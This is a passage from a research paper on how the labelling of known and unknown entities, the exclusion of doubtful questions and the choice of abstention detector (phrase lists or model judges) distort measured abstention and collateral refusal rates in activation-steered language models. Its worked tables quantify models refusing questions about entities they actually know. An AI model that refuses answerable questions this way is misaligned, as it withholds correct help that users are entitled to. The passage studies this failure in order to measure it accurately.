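The error rates also depend on the model, even when the list of entities is the same. In the highest of Brzezinka's ten page-view levels, 32 percent of Bielik-11B's answers and 84 percent of Qwen3-14B's were wrong. Neither model refused any questions in that test. If both had true refusal rates of 0.05 for known entities and 0.80 for unknown ones, and these error shares were used as e, a popularity label would put the collateral refusal rate at 0.29 for Bielik-11B and 0.68 for Qwen3-14B.

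Labels based on existence have the same weakness. Itai and colleagues count every abstention on a question about a real entity as over-abstention, but Qwen3-4B probably can't answer all of those questions, so some of the abstentions are likely to be justified.

### When mislabeled entities are unusual

The formulas assume that how often a model refuses depends only on whether it really knows the entity, not on whether the entity is labeled correctly. Popularity labels probably break this assumption, because the unknown entities they mislabel as known all have well-known names, and a familiar name can make a model answer even when it doesn't know the entity.

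The difference could be large, since Cheang and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama refused only 28 percent of the questions that had led to errors based on a real association. If the model in the earlier example refused questions about the mislabeled entities at a rate of 0.28 instead of 0.80, the measured collateral refusal rate would be 0.12 instead of 0.275. That is closer to the true rate of 0.05, but only because the model would give more false answers about famous entities.

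Refusals can also depend on the type of entity. Gemma-4-12B, for example, refused far more often when asked about people than about cities. The average refusal rate on unknown entities therefore understates the distortion if most of the mislabeled entities are people, and overstates it if most are cities.

### Leaving out the doubtful cases

Many experiments exclude doubtful cases. For the CASAL study of Llama 3.1 8B, the number of excluded questions can be calculated from the totals that Yang and colleagues report for each question set.

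To see how this could affect the scores, suppose a steered model refuses 5 percent of known questions, 80 percent of unknown questions and half of the left-out questions. The second-to-last column counts the left-out questions as known, and the last column counts them as unknown.

| Question set | Known | Left out | Unknown | Collateral refusal rate, left-out questions as known | Abstention rate, left-out questions as unknown |
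|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQA | 16,932 | 4,696 | 131,611 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| PopQA | 3,565 | 771 | 9,931 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA | 97,000 | 10,278 | 31,106 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Without the doubtful questions, the two rates would be 0.05 and 0.80 in every row. Leaving these questions out improves both scores whenever the model refuses them more often than known questions and less often than unknown ones. The effect is largest on the smaller class. On EntityQA, only 3 percent of all questions are doubtful, but adding them to the small known class nearly triples the collateral refusal rate. Precision with equally weighted classes would fall from 0.94 to 0.84.

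A stricter definition of the extremes leaves out more questions. Gekhman and colleagues found that 42 percent of questions fall between the extremes in SliCK. With the shares they found, the collateral refusal rate would rise from 0.05 to 0.34 under the same assumptions.

### Deciding what counts as an abstention

Even with perfect labels, the scores depend on whether the experimenter recognizes abstentions by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" or by having another language model judge each reply.

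On Che and Li's 400 questions about unknown entities, phrase search and the judge found nearly the same number of abstentions before steering, 130 and 132. After steering, phrase search found 369 and the judge found 316. Someone who checked a detector only on unsteered replies would have missed this gap.

Of the 316 abstentions the judge found, only 16 were explicit refusals. The model expressed uncertainty in 116, rejected the entity or the premise in 105, and claimed to be unable to answer in 79. A detector designed for refusals of harmful requests could miss many of these abstentions.

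Che and Li did not compare the judge with the phrase search on known entities, where the difference would affect precision. Suppose the judge had found 40 abstentions on 400 questions about known entities. Combined with the 316 it found on unknown entities, that would give a precision of 316/356, or 0.89. If the phrase search had found 53 more abstentions on known entities, as it did on unknown ones, precision would fall to 369/462, or 0.80, even though the measured abstention rate on unknown entities would be higher.

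Other studies have measured the errors of phrase matching by comparing it with human labels or a judge. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, made models decline harmless topics such as rivers and labeled 934 replies by hand. Phrase matching wrongly flagged 13.1 percent of the replies that weren't abstentions. A reply-length rule, meant to catch replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, lowered this to 8.8 percent.

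Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found the opposite problem when steering models to refuse harmful requests. Their keyword search caught only 46 of 80 refusals, but wrongly flagged one of 80 other replies. It missed replies that objected to a request without using a standard phrase.

For any detector,

measured rate = true rate × share of abstentions caught + (1 − true rate) × share of other replies wrongly flagged

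The table applies these error rates to a model with a true abstention rate of 0.80 and a true collateral refusal rate of 0.05. It assumes that the classes are of equal size and that Vasisht and colleagues' detectors catch every abstention.

| Detector | Abstention rate | Collateral refusal rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Vasisht and colleagues, phrases only | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
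| Vasisht and colleagues, with length rule | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Khan and colleagues, keywords | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

False alarms mostly inflate the collateral refusal rate, because the model answers most questions about known entities and the detector can mistake any of those answers for an abstention. Missed abstentions lower the measured abstention rates for known and unknown entities by a similar proportion, so precision hardly changes even when the detector misses nearly half of all abstentions.

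Model judges make mistakes too. Che and Li's judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on abstentions and on other replies) of 0.94 on 574 replies labeled by people. If it were wrong on 6 percent of each, a true collateral refusal rate of 5 percent would appear as about 10 percent.

Scoring with a phrase list can count correct answers as refusals and can also miss real refusals. Yang and colleagues searched the whole reply for phrases including "difficult to", so a correct answer that described a song as "difficult to classify" would count as a refusal. Their printed list has "unable to identify" but not "unable to verify", which the trained model often wrote when it abstained. The search would have missed refusals on known questions that used only that wording.

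Refusals are also harder to count when strong steering corrupts the text. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the keyword search matched the judge's labels on 78 percent of replies overall but on only 50 percent at the highest strength, where many replies had collapsed into repetition. Brzezinka's random directions produced no refusals, but every reply was corrupted at the strengths where the familiarity direction worked fully. A count of zero refusals can therefore come from either fluent answers or gibberish. Brzezinka's phrase list matched a model's judgments on 95 percent of 60 replies, but it could still miss refusals if steering changed their wording.

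### One steered run, split by type of error

No published steering study seems to score the same steered replies under popularity, accuracy and fabricated-entity labels, so the effects above are calculated rather than measured, except for the recount of Gemma's refusals. The closest experiment is in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), which divided the questions that models get wrong into several classes and measured the effect of steering on each.

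Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 PopQA questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each model gave one greedy answer and five sampled answers per question. When none of the six was correct, they counted a wrong greedy answer as a confident error if at least four of the samples repeated it and as an uncertain error if at most two did. They excluded cases with exactly three repeats from this comparison.

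Their steering direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on questions where none of the six answers was correct and on questions where at least one was. They chose a steering strength that only slightly changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The table shows the increase in abstention in percentage points. The column for both kinds of error weights each kind by its number of questions.

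| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Both kinds of error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 21 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 20 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Labeling only uncertain errors as unknown would give a gain of 44 points for Llama, while labeling only confident errors as unknown would give a gain of 5. This difference is also direct evidence against the assumption that refusal depends only on whether the model knows the answer. In both cases, none of the model's six answers was correct, but it abstained much more readily when its answers varied. Random directions with the same side effect also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones, though far less strongly.

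For a few questions (71 for Llama, 33 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma), the greedy answer was wrong but at least one of the five samples was right. More samples would probably move some of the uncertain errors into this group, since a model with a 15 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each sample gets all five wrong 44 percent of the time.

A rough estimate from the reported figures is that steering Gemma added about 60 abstentions on uncertain errors, 12 on confident errors and 5 on questions it had answered correctly. An accuracy label counts both kinds of error as unknown, so the precision of these added abstentions is 72/77, or 0.94. A label based on whether the model keeps giving the same answer would count the confident errors as known. If the model was also consistent on the 5 correct answers, precision would fall to 60/77, or 0.78.
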